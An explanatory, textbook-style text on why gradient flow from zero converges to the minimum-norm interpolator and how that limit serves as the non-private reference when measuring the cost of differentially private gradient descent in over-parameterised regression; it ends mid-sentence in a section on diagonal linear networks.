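# Gradient flow as the non-private reference in over-parameterised regression

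## Background: over-parameterised regression, gradient flow and differential privacy

Regression predicts a number from a list of measurements, such as the price of a house from its floor area, age and location. A regression model has adjustable numbers called parameters. Training chooses their values so that the predictions come close to the known answers, or labels, in a collection of examples. Classical statistics usually assumes many more examples than parameters. A model is over-parameterised when it has more parameters than training examples, as large neural networks often do. Such a model can typically reproduce every training label exactly, and infinitely many parameter settings do so.

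That abundance complicates research on privacy. A developer who trains on medical or financial records can protect the people in them by adding random noise during training, but the noise usually makes the model worse. Measuring how much worse requires a noise-free model for comparison, and an over-parameterised problem has infinitely many candidates. *Privacy for free in the overparameterized regime* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) uses the one that gradient flow reaches. Gradient flow is an idealised form of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

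### Linear and random-feature regression

Suppose there are n training samples, each an input x of d numbers with a label y. Linear regression multiplies each input number by a parameter and adds up the results, so it has exactly d parameters. A random-feature model first transforms the input. It multiplies x by a matrix V of random numbers with p rows, then applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as the hyperbolic tangent, to each of the p results. This gives a feature vector φ(x) of length p, and the prediction is

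f(x) = φ(x)ᵀθ,

where θ is the vector of p trainable parameters. Linear regression is the special case φ(x) = x.

The random-feature model is a two-layer neural network whose first layer, V, keeps its random initial values while training changes only the output weights θ. Bombari and Mondelli draw the entries of V independently from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/d. Predictions are nonlinear in x but linear in θ, so the model can be analysed with linear algebra. The model also lets p grow while the data stay the same, which plain linear regression does not allow. However, the features never adapt to the task. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that "no feature learning occurs in this model". A theorem about random features therefore does not automatically apply to a network that trains all its layers.

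Stacking the n training feature vectors as rows gives the feature matrix Φ, with n rows and p columns. If Y is the vector of labels, then Φθ − Y lists the model's errors on the training set, and the training loss is their mean square:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ (φ(xᵢ)ᵀθ − yᵢ)² = (1/n) ‖Φθ − Y‖².

Some texts, Zhao's included, multiply the sum by ½ instead of 1/n. That changes the speed of gradient flow but not its path.

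Users of the model care about its expected loss on new data, called the population risk. This is the average of (φ(x)ᵀθ − y)² over new pairs (x, y) from the same source as the training samples. It can't be computed directly from the training samples, and two models with the same training loss can have very different population risks.

### Why a perfect fit names no single model

Each training sample imposes one equation on the parameters, φ(xᵢ)ᵀθ = yᵢ. In a model with three parameters, θ is a point in three-dimensional space. One sample restricts it to a plane, a second generally restricts it to a line, and a third to a single point. With p parameters and n samples whose feature vectors are linearly independent, the solutions form a flat set of dimension p − n. A model with 10,000 parameters and 1,000 such samples therefore has 9,000 independent directions in which θ can move without changing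 the fit to those samples.

Any point in that flat set is an interpolating solution, or interpolator, which means its parameters fit every training label exactly. The directions along the set are called the unseen directions. They are orthogonal to all the training feature vectors, so moving along one changes no training prediction and keeps the loss at zero.

Interpolators can differ greatly in their predictions on new inputs. In Zhao's two-parameter example, a single sample requires θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 1. The interpolators form a line, which includes (1, 0), (0, ½) and (⅕, ⅖). For a new input with feature vector (1, 0), these three models predict 1, 0 and 0.2. All three have zero training loss, so the training loss cannot be used to choose between them.

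Minimising the training loss therefore does not determine a single model. One way to choose among the minimisers is to set an explicit rule. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026), a paper on linear regression, describes a common rule, which is to take an interpolator with the smallest norm, where the norm is some chosen measure of the length of θ. But a training method that ends at an interpolator has also selected one, even if nobody wrote down a rule. In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) stress that when the loss has several minimisers, the training method and its settings significantly influence the solution.

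A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach one interpolator rather than others because of how the method works, not because of the loss. It depends on the starting point and on how the model is parameterised. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) reports a widespread belief that implicit bias helps to explain why large networks predict well on new data, but whether a given bias helps depends on the data, as Zhao also warns.

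### From gradient descent to gradient flow

Gradient descent starts from some θ₀ and repeatedly moves the parameters a short way in the direction in which the training loss falls fastest:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ).

Here η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. For the squared loss, the gradient equals (2/n) Φᵀ(Φθ − Y), a sum of the training feature vectors, each weighted in proportion to the current error on that sample.

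Zhao's two-parameter example has the loss (θ₁ + 2θ₂ − 1)² and starts at (0, 0). A step size of 0.05 takes the parameters to (0.1, 0.2), then to (0.15, 0.3), and on towards (0.2, 0.4), halving the error on the sample at every step. A step size of 0.25 overshoots, so the error changes sign and grows by half at every step, and the parameters diverge. Results about gradient descent therefore need conditions on the step size η.

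Gradient flow removes them. Let the step size shrink towards zero while the number of steps grows to match, and the sequence of jumps becomes a smooth path θ(t) that solves

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), with θ(0) the starting point.

In the example, the error then decays as e⁻¹⁰ᵗ. Vardi notes that theorists prove many implicit-bias results for gradient flow because it is often easier to analyse. Gradient flow is an idealisation of gradient descent with small steps, so a long enough run of such steps approximates it.

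As t goes to infinity, the path approaches the gradient-flow limit θ*. For the squared loss and a start at zero, θ* is the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm, which is (0.2, 0.4) in the example. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) credits the corresponding fact about gradient descent to a 1996 work by Engl and colleagues, so this part of the theory predates the interest in over-parameterised networks.

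### Differential privacy

A trained model can leak its training data, and the standard formal protection is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It is a property of the training method and not of any one trained model. Take two data sets D and D′ that are neighbours, meaning that they differ in one person's record. A randomised method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

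P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The probabilities refer only to the method's own random choices. Because D and D′ can swap roles, the bound holds in both directions. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two conventions for neighbours: one data set may lack a record that the other has, or both may have the same size and differ in the content of one record. The choice affects how much noise a given ε requires. The second convention fits training on a fixed number n of samples.

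When δ = 0 and ε = 1, one person's record can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e¹, or about 2.72, in either direction. If someone inspects the model to work out whether a particular person's record was in the data, Bayes' rule implies that their odds that it was can rise by at most the same factor. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the upper bound on the probability for an observer who starts at even odds as e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1. An observer who starts at 1% can reach at most about 2.7%.

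By the same formula, the guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, the odds can rise almost 3,000-fold, which would take a belief from 50% to 99.97%. These are worst-case limits, and an actual attacker may learn far less. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, report that the literature recommends ε below 1 but that larger values are used in practice. Bombari and Mondelli list 1, 2, 4 and 8 as typical choices.

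The second parameter, δ, allows a small violation of the e^ε bound. Every method satisfies the definition when δ = 1. Even with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, a method can satisfy it by picking one of n records at random and publishing it in full, so practitioners keep δ below 1/n.

A method without randomness is not differentially private if changing one person's record changes its output. The output it gives on D then has probability 1 on D and probability 0 on D′, which no finite ε allows. Gradient flow with a fixed starting point and fixed features is such a method, so its limit can serve only as the non-private side of a comparison.

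### Three changes that make gradient descent private

Differentially private gradient descent (DP-GD) changes ordinary gradient descent in three places to hide any one person's influence on the parameters under random noise. The amount of noise has to match the largest influence one person could have.

With the squared loss, one sample's influence on the average gradient has no upper limit, because a sample with a huge error has a huge gradient. DP-GD therefore first clips the gradients by computing each sample's gradient separately and scaling any that is longer than a chosen constant C down to length C. After clipping, replacing one of the n samples can shift the average gradient by at most 2C/n.

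The second change is that the algorithm adds independent Gaussian noise to every parameter at each step, after moving against the averaged clipped gradient. In the version Bombari and Mondelli analyse, the noise has standard deviation √η · (2C/n) · σ, where σ is a noise multiplier determined by the privacy target.

Every step reveals a little more about the data, so the third change is to stop after a set number of steps T. This is a form of early stopping, which means ending training at a finite time, before the model fits the training labels exactly. Bombari and Mondelli prove that their algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private, for ε below 8 log(1/δ), if

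σ ≥ √(ηT) · √(8 log(1/δ)) / ε.

The product ηT is the total training time, the counterpart of t in gradient flow. Adding up the noise of all T steps, and ignoring the pull of the gradients in the meantime, gives each parameter a random displacement with standard deviation

ηT · 2C √(8 log(1/δ)) / (nε).

This displacement doubles when the training time doubles or ε is halved, and it halves when the number of samples doubles. Users of DP-GD therefore face a trade-off that gradient flow does not have. If they stop too early, the model has not learned enough, and if they train too long, the noise outweighs what it has learned.

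Developers of large models mostly use a close relative, DP-SGD, which computes each step from a random batch of samples instead of all n. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) lists Google and Meta among the users of DP-SGD and describes Google's VaultGemma, a large language model trained with differential privacy. For simplicity, Bombari and Mondelli use all n samples at each step, so their results concern a different algorithm from the one used in production.

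### Measuring the cost against a reference

Excess population risk is the usual measure of how much privacy worsens a model's predictions. It is the private solution's expected loss on new data minus that of a chosen reference. Because both losses are measured on new data, fitting the training labels less exactly does not in itself increase the excess risk.

A private model's excess loss depends on the reference it is compared with. Suppose the private model has an expected loss of 0.30. Its excess over a non-private model with a loss of 0.28 is 0.02, so privacy seems to add little loss. If the best predictor of the same form, chosen with full knowledge of the data's distribution, has a loss of 0.10, the excess over it is 0.20, but most of that gap comes from limited data, not from the noise. The excess can also be negative if the reference has fitted errors in the training labels that the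 private model avoided by stopping early.

Earlier theorists often used the best possible predictor as their reference. Bombari and Mondelli instead use the gradient-flow limit θ* of the same random-feature model, started at zero and trained with the same loss, and they bound the absolute difference in risk between the private solution and θ*. This choice is attractive because the private and non-private training then differ only in the clipping, the noise and the stopping time. However, a small excess risk is reassuring only if θ* itself predicts well, which zero training loss does not guarantee. Before judging how much privacy harms prediction, we therefore need to know which of the infinitely many interpolators gradient flow reaches and why that one is a useful reference.

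## Squared loss started at zero: convergence to the minimum-norm interpolator

When training starts at θ(0) = 0 with the squared loss, gradient flow converges to the minimum-norm interpolator, θ* = Φ⁺Y. There are two standard proofs. One solves the differential equation, which gives the parameters at every time t and therefore how fast they converge. The other uses only the fact that every gradient is a linear combination of the training feature vectors. It doesn't give the rate of convergence, but it also covers gradient descent with finite steps, random batches and momentum.

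Both proofs need predictions that are linear in θ and features that stay fixed during training, as in linear and random-feature regression. Neither applies directly to a network whose layers are all trained.

### Solving the flow

Suppose the n training feature vectors are linearly independent. Then the n-by-n matrix K = ΦΦᵀ is invertible. Its entries are the inner products φ(xᵢ)ᵀφ(xⱼ) between pairs of training samples, and researchers call it the kernel matrix. In this case the Moore–Penrose inverse has an explicit form:

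Φ⁺ = ΦᵀK⁻¹.

Multiplying by Φ gives ΦΦ⁺Y = KK⁻¹Y = Y, so Φ⁺Y fits every label. It remains to show that the flow goes there.

With the gradient of the squared loss written out, gradient flow is

dθ/dt = −(2/n) Φᵀ(Φθ − Y).

*Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey of the links between signal recovery and deep learning, contains a short solution. The trick is to follow the displacement from the target, z(t) = θ(t) − Φ⁺Y, instead of θ itself. Because Y = ΦΦ⁺Y, the training errors Φθ − Y equal Φz, and the equation becomes

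dz/dt = −(2/n) ΦᵀΦ z.

The labels have dropped out. If z were a single number and ΦᵀΦ a single number λ, the solution would be ordinary exponential decay, z(t) = e^(−2λt/n) z(0). The same formula holds for vectors if we define the exponential of a matrix by the usual power series, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …. A start at zero means z(0) = −Φ⁺Y, and adding Φ⁺Y back gives the closed form of the flow:

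θ(t) = (I − exp(−2ΦᵀΦt/n)) Φ⁺Y.

Bombari and Mondelli use this formula in their analysis of private training. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019) give an equivalent formula with the loss halved, so their flow takes twice as long to cover the same path.

The matrix exponential is easiest to read one direction at a time. ΦᵀΦ is a symmetric p-by-p matrix, so it has p mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. These are directions v that the matrix only stretches, ΦᵀΦv = λv, by a factor λ that is zero or positive. Take v to have length 1, and let c(t) = vᵀθ(t) be the coordinate of the parameters along v and c* the coordinate of Φ⁺Y. Then

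c(t) = (1 − e^(−2λt/n)) c*.

Each coordinate thus closes its gap to the target at its own rate, 2λ/n, and none of them affects the others.

The eigenvalue λ equals ‖Φv‖², the sum over the training samples of the squared component of φ(xᵢ) along v. The coordinate along v therefore converges faster when the training features have larger components in that direction. If λ = 0, every training feature vector is perpendicular to v, and we call v an unseen direction. The exponential then stays at 1 and the coordinate stays at 0.

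With n linearly independent feature vectors, ΦᵀΦ has n positive eigenvalues and p − n zero eigenvalues, so only n coordinates of θ(t) in its eigenbasis move. As t goes to infinity, the exponentials with positive λ vanish and θ(t) approaches Φ⁺Y.

### A three-parameter example

Take two training samples and three parameters. The first sample has features (3, 0, 0) and label 3, and the second has features (0, 1, 0) and label 1. Fitting both requires 3θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = 1 but leaves θ₃ free, so the interpolators are the points (1, 1, s) for every real number s.

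Here ΦᵀΦ is diagonal with entries 9, 1 and 0, so the eigendirections are simply the three coordinate axes. Since n = 2, the rate 2λ/n equals λ, and the flow is

θ(t) = (1 − e⁻⁹ᵗ, 1 − e⁻ᵗ, 0).

| Time t | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ | Prediction for sample 1 (label 3) | Prediction for sample 2 (label 1) | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.989 | 0.393 | 0 | 2.967 | 0.393 | 0.184 |
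| 5 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0 | 3.000 | 0.993 | 0.00002 |
| ∞ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

At t = 0.5 the first parameter has covered 99% of the distance from 0 to 1, and the second only 39%. The second does not reach 99% until t ≈ 4.6. The first converges faster because its feature has size 3. A given shortfall in θ₁ therefore causes three times as large an error in the prediction, and a given error causes three times as large a gradient, so the rate is nine times higher.

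The third parameter stays at 0, but the data do not favour 0 over any other value. Both training samples have a zero in that position, so the training loss is the same for every θ₃. For a new input with features (0, 0, 1), the gradient-flow limit (1, 1, 0) predicts 0, whereas the interpolator (1, 1, 5) predicts 5. The prediction of 0 comes entirely from the starting point. If θ₃ started at a non-zero value, it would keep that value.

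In most problems the eigendirections are not the coordinate axes. Zhao's single sample with features (1, 2) and label 1 has one eigendirection along (1, 2), with λ = 5, and an unseen direction along (2, −1). With n = 1 the rate is 2 × 5 = 10, which gives the decay e⁻¹⁰ᵗ in that example. Both parameters move in the fixed ratio 1:2.

### Why the limit is the shortest interpolator

The closed form shows where the flow ends, but only the other proof makes it obvious why that point is the shortest interpolator. The gradient is always a weighted sum of the training feature vectors. The set of all such sums is their span, which in the example is the plane θ₃ = 0. Training starts at zero, which lies in the span, so the parameters never leave it. The parameters and their limit therefore always have the form θ = Φᵀα, where α is a list of n weights, one per training sample.

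Only one interpolator lies in the span. If two interpolators lie in the span, so does their difference w. Both give the same prediction on every training sample, so φ(xᵢ)ᵀw = 0 for each i, and w is perpendicular to all the training feature vectors. It is therefore perpendicular to every linear combination of them, including w itself. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to itself, so the two interpolators are equal.

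That point is also the shortest, by Pythagoras' theorem. Any other interpolator has the form θ* + z, where z is a non-zero vector made of unseen directions. Since θ* lies in the span and z is perpendicular to it,

‖θ* + z‖² = ‖θ*‖² + ‖z‖².

Adding z can only make the vector longer. In the example, (1, 1, s) has squared length 2 + s², which is smallest at s = 0.

Gradient flow contains no step that measures or reduces the length of θ. In the example, the length grows throughout training, from 0 to √2 ≈ 1.41. The limit is still the shortest θ that fits the labels, because training starts at zero and adds only multiples of the training feature vectors. *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021), a survey of the statistical theory, explains this using constrained optimisation. The problem "find the shortest θ with Φθ = Y" has two optimality conditions: θ fits the labels, and θ is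 a combination of the training feature vectors. Any θ that meets both conditions solves the problem, regardless of the procedure that produced it.

The weights α are easy to find. Substituting θ = Φᵀα into Φθ = Y gives Kα = Y, so α = K⁻¹Y, which leads back to θ* = ΦᵀK⁻¹Y. In the example the weights are ⅓ and 1, and ⅓ × (3, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0). Computing θ* this way means solving n equations in n unknowns, however large p is. A model with 10,000 parameters and 1,000 samples needs only 1,000 equations. The prediction on a new input also takes a simple form:

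f(x) = Σ αᵢ φ(x)ᵀφ(xᵢ).

The limit therefore predicts by comparing the new features with those of each training sample and adding up the weighted similarities.

Zhao separates the question of whether training reaches zero loss from the question of which zero-loss point it reaches. The span argument answers only the second. For a linear model, the closed form answers both. In more complicated models, it is often easier to prove which interpolator training would reach than to prove that it reaches one at all.

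### When the flow fits the labels, and how long it takes

To see how fast the errors shrink, let r(t) = Φθ(t) − Y be the vector of training errors. Multiplying the flow equation by Φ gives

dr/dt = −(2/n) K r, so r(t) = −exp(−2Kt/n) Y.

K and ΦᵀΦ have the same positive eigenvalues, so the rates are the ones found above. If K is invertible, all n of its eigenvalues are positive and the errors decay to zero for every possible set of labels. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, bounds the whole error vector:

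‖r(t)‖ ≤ e^(−2λ_min t/n) ‖Y‖.

Cutting the error by a factor of 100 therefore takes a training time of at most n ln(100) / (2λ_min), or about 2.3 n/λ_min. In the three-parameter example, λ_min = 1 and n = 2, which gives the 4.6 found earlier.

K is not invertible if the feature vectors are linearly dependent, as they are when p is smaller than n or when two samples have identical features. The flow from zero still converges to Φ⁺Y, because the proof in *Compressive Sensing* does not require K to be invertible. But if two samples with identical features have different labels, no parameters fit both, so the limit is not an interpolator.

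Nearly identical samples cause a milder version of the same problem. If the two feature vectors in the example are instead (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0), the eigenvalues of K are about 2.005 and 0.005. If both labels are 1, the limit is (1, 0, 0), and the error falls to 1% of its initial size by t ≈ 2.3. If the labels are 1 and 0, the limit is (1, −10, 0), and the same reduction takes until t ≈ 854.

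The model can fit two equal labels using only the large feature that the samples share. To fit two unequal labels, it needs a large weight on the feature of size 0.1 that distinguishes the samples, and that weight takes a long time to build up. The bound based on λ_min is a worst case over all labels, so it can be far too pessimistic when the labels vary mainly along the directions with large eigenvalues.

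For random features, Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with high probability over the data and the random first layer, K is invertible and λ_min is at least of order p, so the slowest rate is at least of order p/n. Their proof assumes that p is at least of order n² and that n is much larger than d but much smaller than d^(3/2), along with conditions on the inputs and the nonlinearity. They note that earlier work assumes only that p is much larger than n to show that the model can fit its labels. They also find a gap between the d largest eigenvalues and the rest, so under their assumptions d directions converge well before the remaining n − d.

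The same eigenvalue controls the length of the limit. From θ* = ΦᵀK⁻¹Y it follows that

‖θ*‖² = YᵀK⁻¹Y ≤ ‖Y‖² / λ_min.

With bounded labels, ‖Y‖² is at most of order n, so ‖θ*‖ is at most of order √(n/p). Bombari and Mondelli report that ‖θ*‖ is exactly of this order. Quadrupling the number of random features therefore roughly halves the length of the minimum-norm interpolator, because more features contribute to each prediction.

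### Gradient descent, random batches and momentum

The reference θ* is relevant to practice even though people don't run gradient flow on a computer, because the methods they do run reach the same point when they start at zero and train until the loss vanishes.

With ordinary gradient descent, one step of size η multiplies the gap along an eigendirection by 1 − 2ηλ/n. After k steps from zero the coordinate is

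cₖ = (1 − (1 − 2ηλ/n)ᵏ) c*.

The power shrinks to zero in every direction with positive λ if η is below n/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. In unseen directions the factor is 1 and the coordinate stays at 0. The limit is again Φ⁺Y. Bartlett and colleagues state that the limit is the same for any step size that makes gradient descent converge.

Gradient descent can reach the same limit as the flow even when its steps are too large for its path to resemble the flow's. In the three-parameter example, the step-size threshold is 2/9 ≈ 0.22. With η = 0.2, the first parameter moves from 0 to 1.8, then 0.36, then 1.51, overshooting its limit of 1 at every step, while under the flow it would rise smoothly. Gradient descent still converges to (1, 1, 0).

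Gradient descent needs small steps to follow the flow's path closely. At t = 0.5 the flow has θ₂ = 0.393, while five steps of size 0.1 give 0.410 and fifty steps of size 0.01 give 0.395. Ali and colleagues give a general bound on this gap that is proportional to the step size but grows exponentially with the training time. The bound is useful for comparing gradient descent with the flow at a fixed time, as in early stopping. It cannot show that the two agree as time goes to infinity, but the span argument can.

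A large λ_max also slows gradient descent, because the threshold on η keeps the steps small enough for the fastest direction, and convergence in the slowest direction then takes many steps. The number of steps grows in proportion to λ_max/λ_min, which is 9 in the three-parameter example and about 400 for the nearly identical samples. Multiplying all the features by 10 speeds up the flow by a factor of 100, but it does not reduce the number of gradient descent steps, because the largest allowed η shrinks by the same factor.

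Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient on a random batch, as DP-SGD does, but without clipping or noise. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the span argument to this case. A batch gradient is a combination of the feature vectors in the batch, so it also lies in the span. The rest of the argument is unchanged, so the random choice of batches affects the path but not the interpolator SGD reaches.

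Over-parameterisation allows SGD to converge with a constant step size. At an interpolator the error on each sample is zero, so the gradient of every batch is zero too. If some labels could not be fitted, the sample gradients would not all be zero at the same point, and SGD would keep fluctuating.

Momentum methods add a part of the previous movement to each new step. Gunasekar and colleagues cover a general form of them:

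θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + a(θₖ − θₖ₋₁) − η ∇L(θₖ + b(θₖ − θₖ₋₁)).

Setting b = 0 gives Polyak's heavy-ball method of 1964, and setting a = b gives Nesterov's accelerated method of 1983. If the method starts at zero, every term on the right-hand side lies in the span, so the sum does too. This holds even if a, b and η change from step to step.

All of these results assume that training reaches zero loss. If the step sizes shrink too quickly, gradient descent can stall at a point in the span that does not fit the labels. Two methods stopped at the same non-zero loss can also be at different points. But when runs do fit the labels, the solution does not depend on step size, batch size or momentum. This makes θ* a convenient non-private reference, because comparing private training with gradient flow also compares it with fully trained SGD from the same starting point.

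Other popular methods, such as AdaGrad, leave the span. AdaGrad divides each parameter's step by the square root of the sum of that parameter's past squared gradients. On Zhao's sample with features (1, 2), every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), and the division cancels the factor of 2. Both parameters then move by equal amounts and end at (⅓, ⅓) instead of (0.2, 0.4). That point also fits the label, but its length is 0.471 rather than the minimum of 0.447. Gunasekar and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Wilson and colleagues, who found that some standard networks also perform differently on new data when trained with such adaptive methods.

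DP-GD leaves the span because its noise also moves θ along the unseen directions. The gradient of the squared loss has no component in those directions, so it cannot undo this movement.

### From inverse problems to implicit bias

The mathematics predates even the 1996 work by Engl and colleagues. Ali and colleagues trace it to inverse problems, where the goal is to reconstruct an unknown quantity from indirect measurements, such as an image from scanner readings. Applied mathematicians solved these problems with Landweber iterations, which are gradient descent on the squared error. In 1974, Strand studied stopping these iterations early.

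They faced the same difficulty as in the example with nearly identical samples. A small difference between two measurements becomes a large coefficient in a direction with a small eigenvalue, so measurement errors can overwhelm the reconstruction. Gradient descent fits those directions last, so stopping it early keeps out most of the amplified error. Morgan and Bourlard reported in 1989 that early stopping helped when training neural networks, and in the 2000s statisticians studied it for boosting, which combines many simple predictors.

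The papers of 2017 and 2018 had a different purpose, which was to explain through the training method why large networks predicted well on new data, often without any explicit penalty on complexity. Gunasekar and colleagues took the least-squares result as known and asked whether other training methods have limits that are equally easy to describe. They found such a description for mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent that measures distance differently. For steepest descent with a general norm, they showed that the expected description can fail even with vanishing step sizes.

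Most of this work concerned only the end point, but Ali and colleagues studied the whole path and compared it with ridge regression, which adds an explicit penalty on the length of θ. Research on private training needs both the end point, as its reference, and the path. Bombari and Mondelli use the closed form to work out how far the flow still is from θ* when private training stops.

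## Other starting points and other parameterisations

Gradient flow on the squared loss ends at the minimum-norm interpolator if training starts at zero and adjusts the predictor's coefficients directly. Most neural networks meet neither condition, because they start from random weights and their predictions depend on products of weights from successive layers. In linear and random-feature regression, a different start only adds an easily computed term to the limit. Changing the parameterisation can change which kind of interpolator the flow converges to.

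### Starting elsewhere in the same model

Let training start at θ₀. The displacement from the target, z(t) = θ(t) − Φ⁺Y, obeys the same equation as before but now begins at θ₀ − Φ⁺Y. Only its part in the unseen directions survives, and that part comes entirely from θ₀. If P = Φ⁺Φ is the projection onto the span of the training feature vectors, then

θ(t) → Φ⁺Y + (I − P)θ₀.

In the three-parameter example, where the interpolators are (1, 1, s), gradient flow from (0, 0, 2) converges to (1, 1, 2). It reaches the same point from (5, −3, 2), because the data determine the first two coordinates. From (5, −3, 0) it converges to the minimum-norm interpolator (1, 1, 0), as it does from zero, because the starting point has no component in the unseen direction.

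Gradient flow converges to the interpolator nearest to its starting point θ₀. The squared distance from (0, 0, 2) to (1, 1, s) is 2 + (s − 2)², which is smallest at s = 2. The general proof is the earlier argument from Pythagoras' theorem, with distances measured from θ₀ instead of zero. Gunasekar and colleagues state the same result for gradient descent with finite steps and for random batches.

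### What a random start adds to the error

On a new input x, the extra term changes the prediction by φ(x)ᵀ(I − P)θ₀, whatever the training labels are. Suppose the entries of θ₀ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s², drawn without regard to the data. On average over such starts, the change is as likely to help as to hurt, so only its square survives. The expected squared error at x rises by exactly

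s² ‖(I − P)φ(x)‖²,

which is s² times the squared distance from the new feature vector to the span of the training ones.

The increase can be large when p is much greater than n. If the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1/p, the average increase is s²(1 − n/p). With 10,000 parameters, it is 0.9s² for 1,000 samples and 0.1s² for 9,000. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) describes the same effect under early stopping. The error grows linearly with the size of the initial weights when there are fewer samples than input dimensions, but does not depend on it when there are more.

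Wide neural networks show a similar effect. In the kernel regime, the weights move so little during training that the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients of its output with respect to the weights at initialisation. Zhang and Xu (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, prove that such a network also ends at the solution nearest to its starting weights, and that a random non-zero initial output increases its error on new data. *Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?* (2020) gives a lower bound on the test error of a very wide L-layer network. The bound grows like the L-th power of the scale of the initial weights, although the training error always reaches zero.

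Zhang and Xu propose an antisymmetrical initialisation that makes the network's initial output zero. A common way to do this is to duplicate each unit with the opposite sign, so that the copies cancel at first and then separate during training. Setting every weight of a multi-layer network to zero would also make the output zero, but all the gradients would be zero too, so the network would not train.

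In a random-feature model, only the output weights are trained, so θ₀ = 0 works without such a trick. Starting at zero removes the random term, so for given features the limit depends only on the data.

A nonzero start can be more accurate than zero. If the labels are noise-free and come from true coefficients β, the limit's coefficient error is (I − P)(θ₀ − β), so a start closer to β in the unseen directions gives more accurate coefficients. If β = (1, 1, 2) in the three-parameter example, gradient flow recovers β exactly from (0, 0, 2) but not from zero. However, choosing such a start requires information that the training samples do not contain, and random starts centred on zero increase the error on average.

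### The same predictor written as a product of weights

A linear predictor can also be trained through other parameters. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyse a diagonal linear network, a simple two-layer network in which each input has its own weights and no connection to the others. They write each coefficient as

θᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

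and run gradient flow on u and v. Every θ has this form, so the network can express exactly the same predictors as linear regression. Training starts with all uᵢ = vᵢ = α, where α > 0 is the starting scale. The coefficients θ therefore start at zero whatever α is.

Let gᵢ be the slope of the training loss with respect to θᵢ. By the chain rule,

duᵢ/dt = −2gᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2gᵢvᵢ.

At each moment uᵢ shrinks at the same relative rate as vᵢ grows, or the reverse, so the product uᵢvᵢ keeps its initial value α². The coefficient then follows

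dθᵢ/dt = −4(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)gᵢ = −4√(θᵢ² + 4α⁴) gᵢ.

Ordinary gradient flow on θ would have dθᵢ/dt = −gᵢ. In the diagonal network, each coefficient has its own speed, which increases with its size. Dividing by the speed gives

d/dt [¼ arcsinh(θᵢ/2α²)] = −gᵢ,

where arcsinh is the inverse of the hyperbolic sine. The expression in brackets is the slope of a convex function, the hyperbolic entropy:

R(θ) = ¼ Σ [θᵢ arcsinh(θᵢ/2α²) − √(θᵢ² + 4α⁴) + 2α²].

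The equation is now d∇R(θ)/dt = −∇L(θ), a mirror flow with potential R. Gradients accumulate in the transformed coefficients ∇R(θ), not in θ itself.

The span argument also applies to these transformed coefficients, ∇R(θ). They start at zero and change only by linear combinations of the training feature vectors, so their final value is one too. If the final θ also fits the labels, it meets both optimality conditions for minimising R(θ) subject to Φθ = Y, so the flow ends at the interpolator with the smallest R rather than the smallest Euclidean norm.

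Woodworth and colleagues assume that the flow reaches an interpolator. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, prove that it does for any positive starting values of u and v. They also show that if the coefficients form a matrix parameterised as UUᵀ, then in general no potential R describes the flow.

For other starting points of a mirror flow, a different notion of distance takes the place of the Euclidean one. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that mirror descent, the version with finite steps, ends at the interpolator with the smallest Bregman divergence from the start:

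D(θ, θ₀) = R(θ) − R(θ₀) − ∇R(θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀).

The Bregman divergence of R measures how far R(θ) lies above the tangent plane to R at θ₀. When R(θ) = ½‖θ‖², it equals half the squared Euclidean distance from θ₀, so minimising it over the interpolators gives the one nearest to θ₀ in that distance. The proof assumes that the step sizes let training reach zero loss.

### Why the starting scale matters

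When α is large, the term 4α⁴ dominates the square root, so every coefficient moves at nearly 8α² times its slope. This is ordinary gradient flow run faster, and it ends near the minimum-norm interpolator. The same result follows from the potential R, which is nearly proportional to ‖θ‖² when the coefficients are small compared with α².

When α is small, a coefficient near zero barely moves, while one that has already grown moves at about 4|θᵢ| times its slope. Coefficients with steep early slopes grow exponentially and fit the labels while the others are still near zero. The solution is therefore sparse, with few sizeable coefficients. For small α, R is nearly proportional to the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values |θᵢ|.

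Zhao's single sample, with features (1, 2) and label 1, shows the transition. The optimality conditions give θ₁ = 2α² sinh(ν) and θ₂ = 2α² sinh(2ν), with the number ν chosen so that θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 1. Solving for ν gives these limits:

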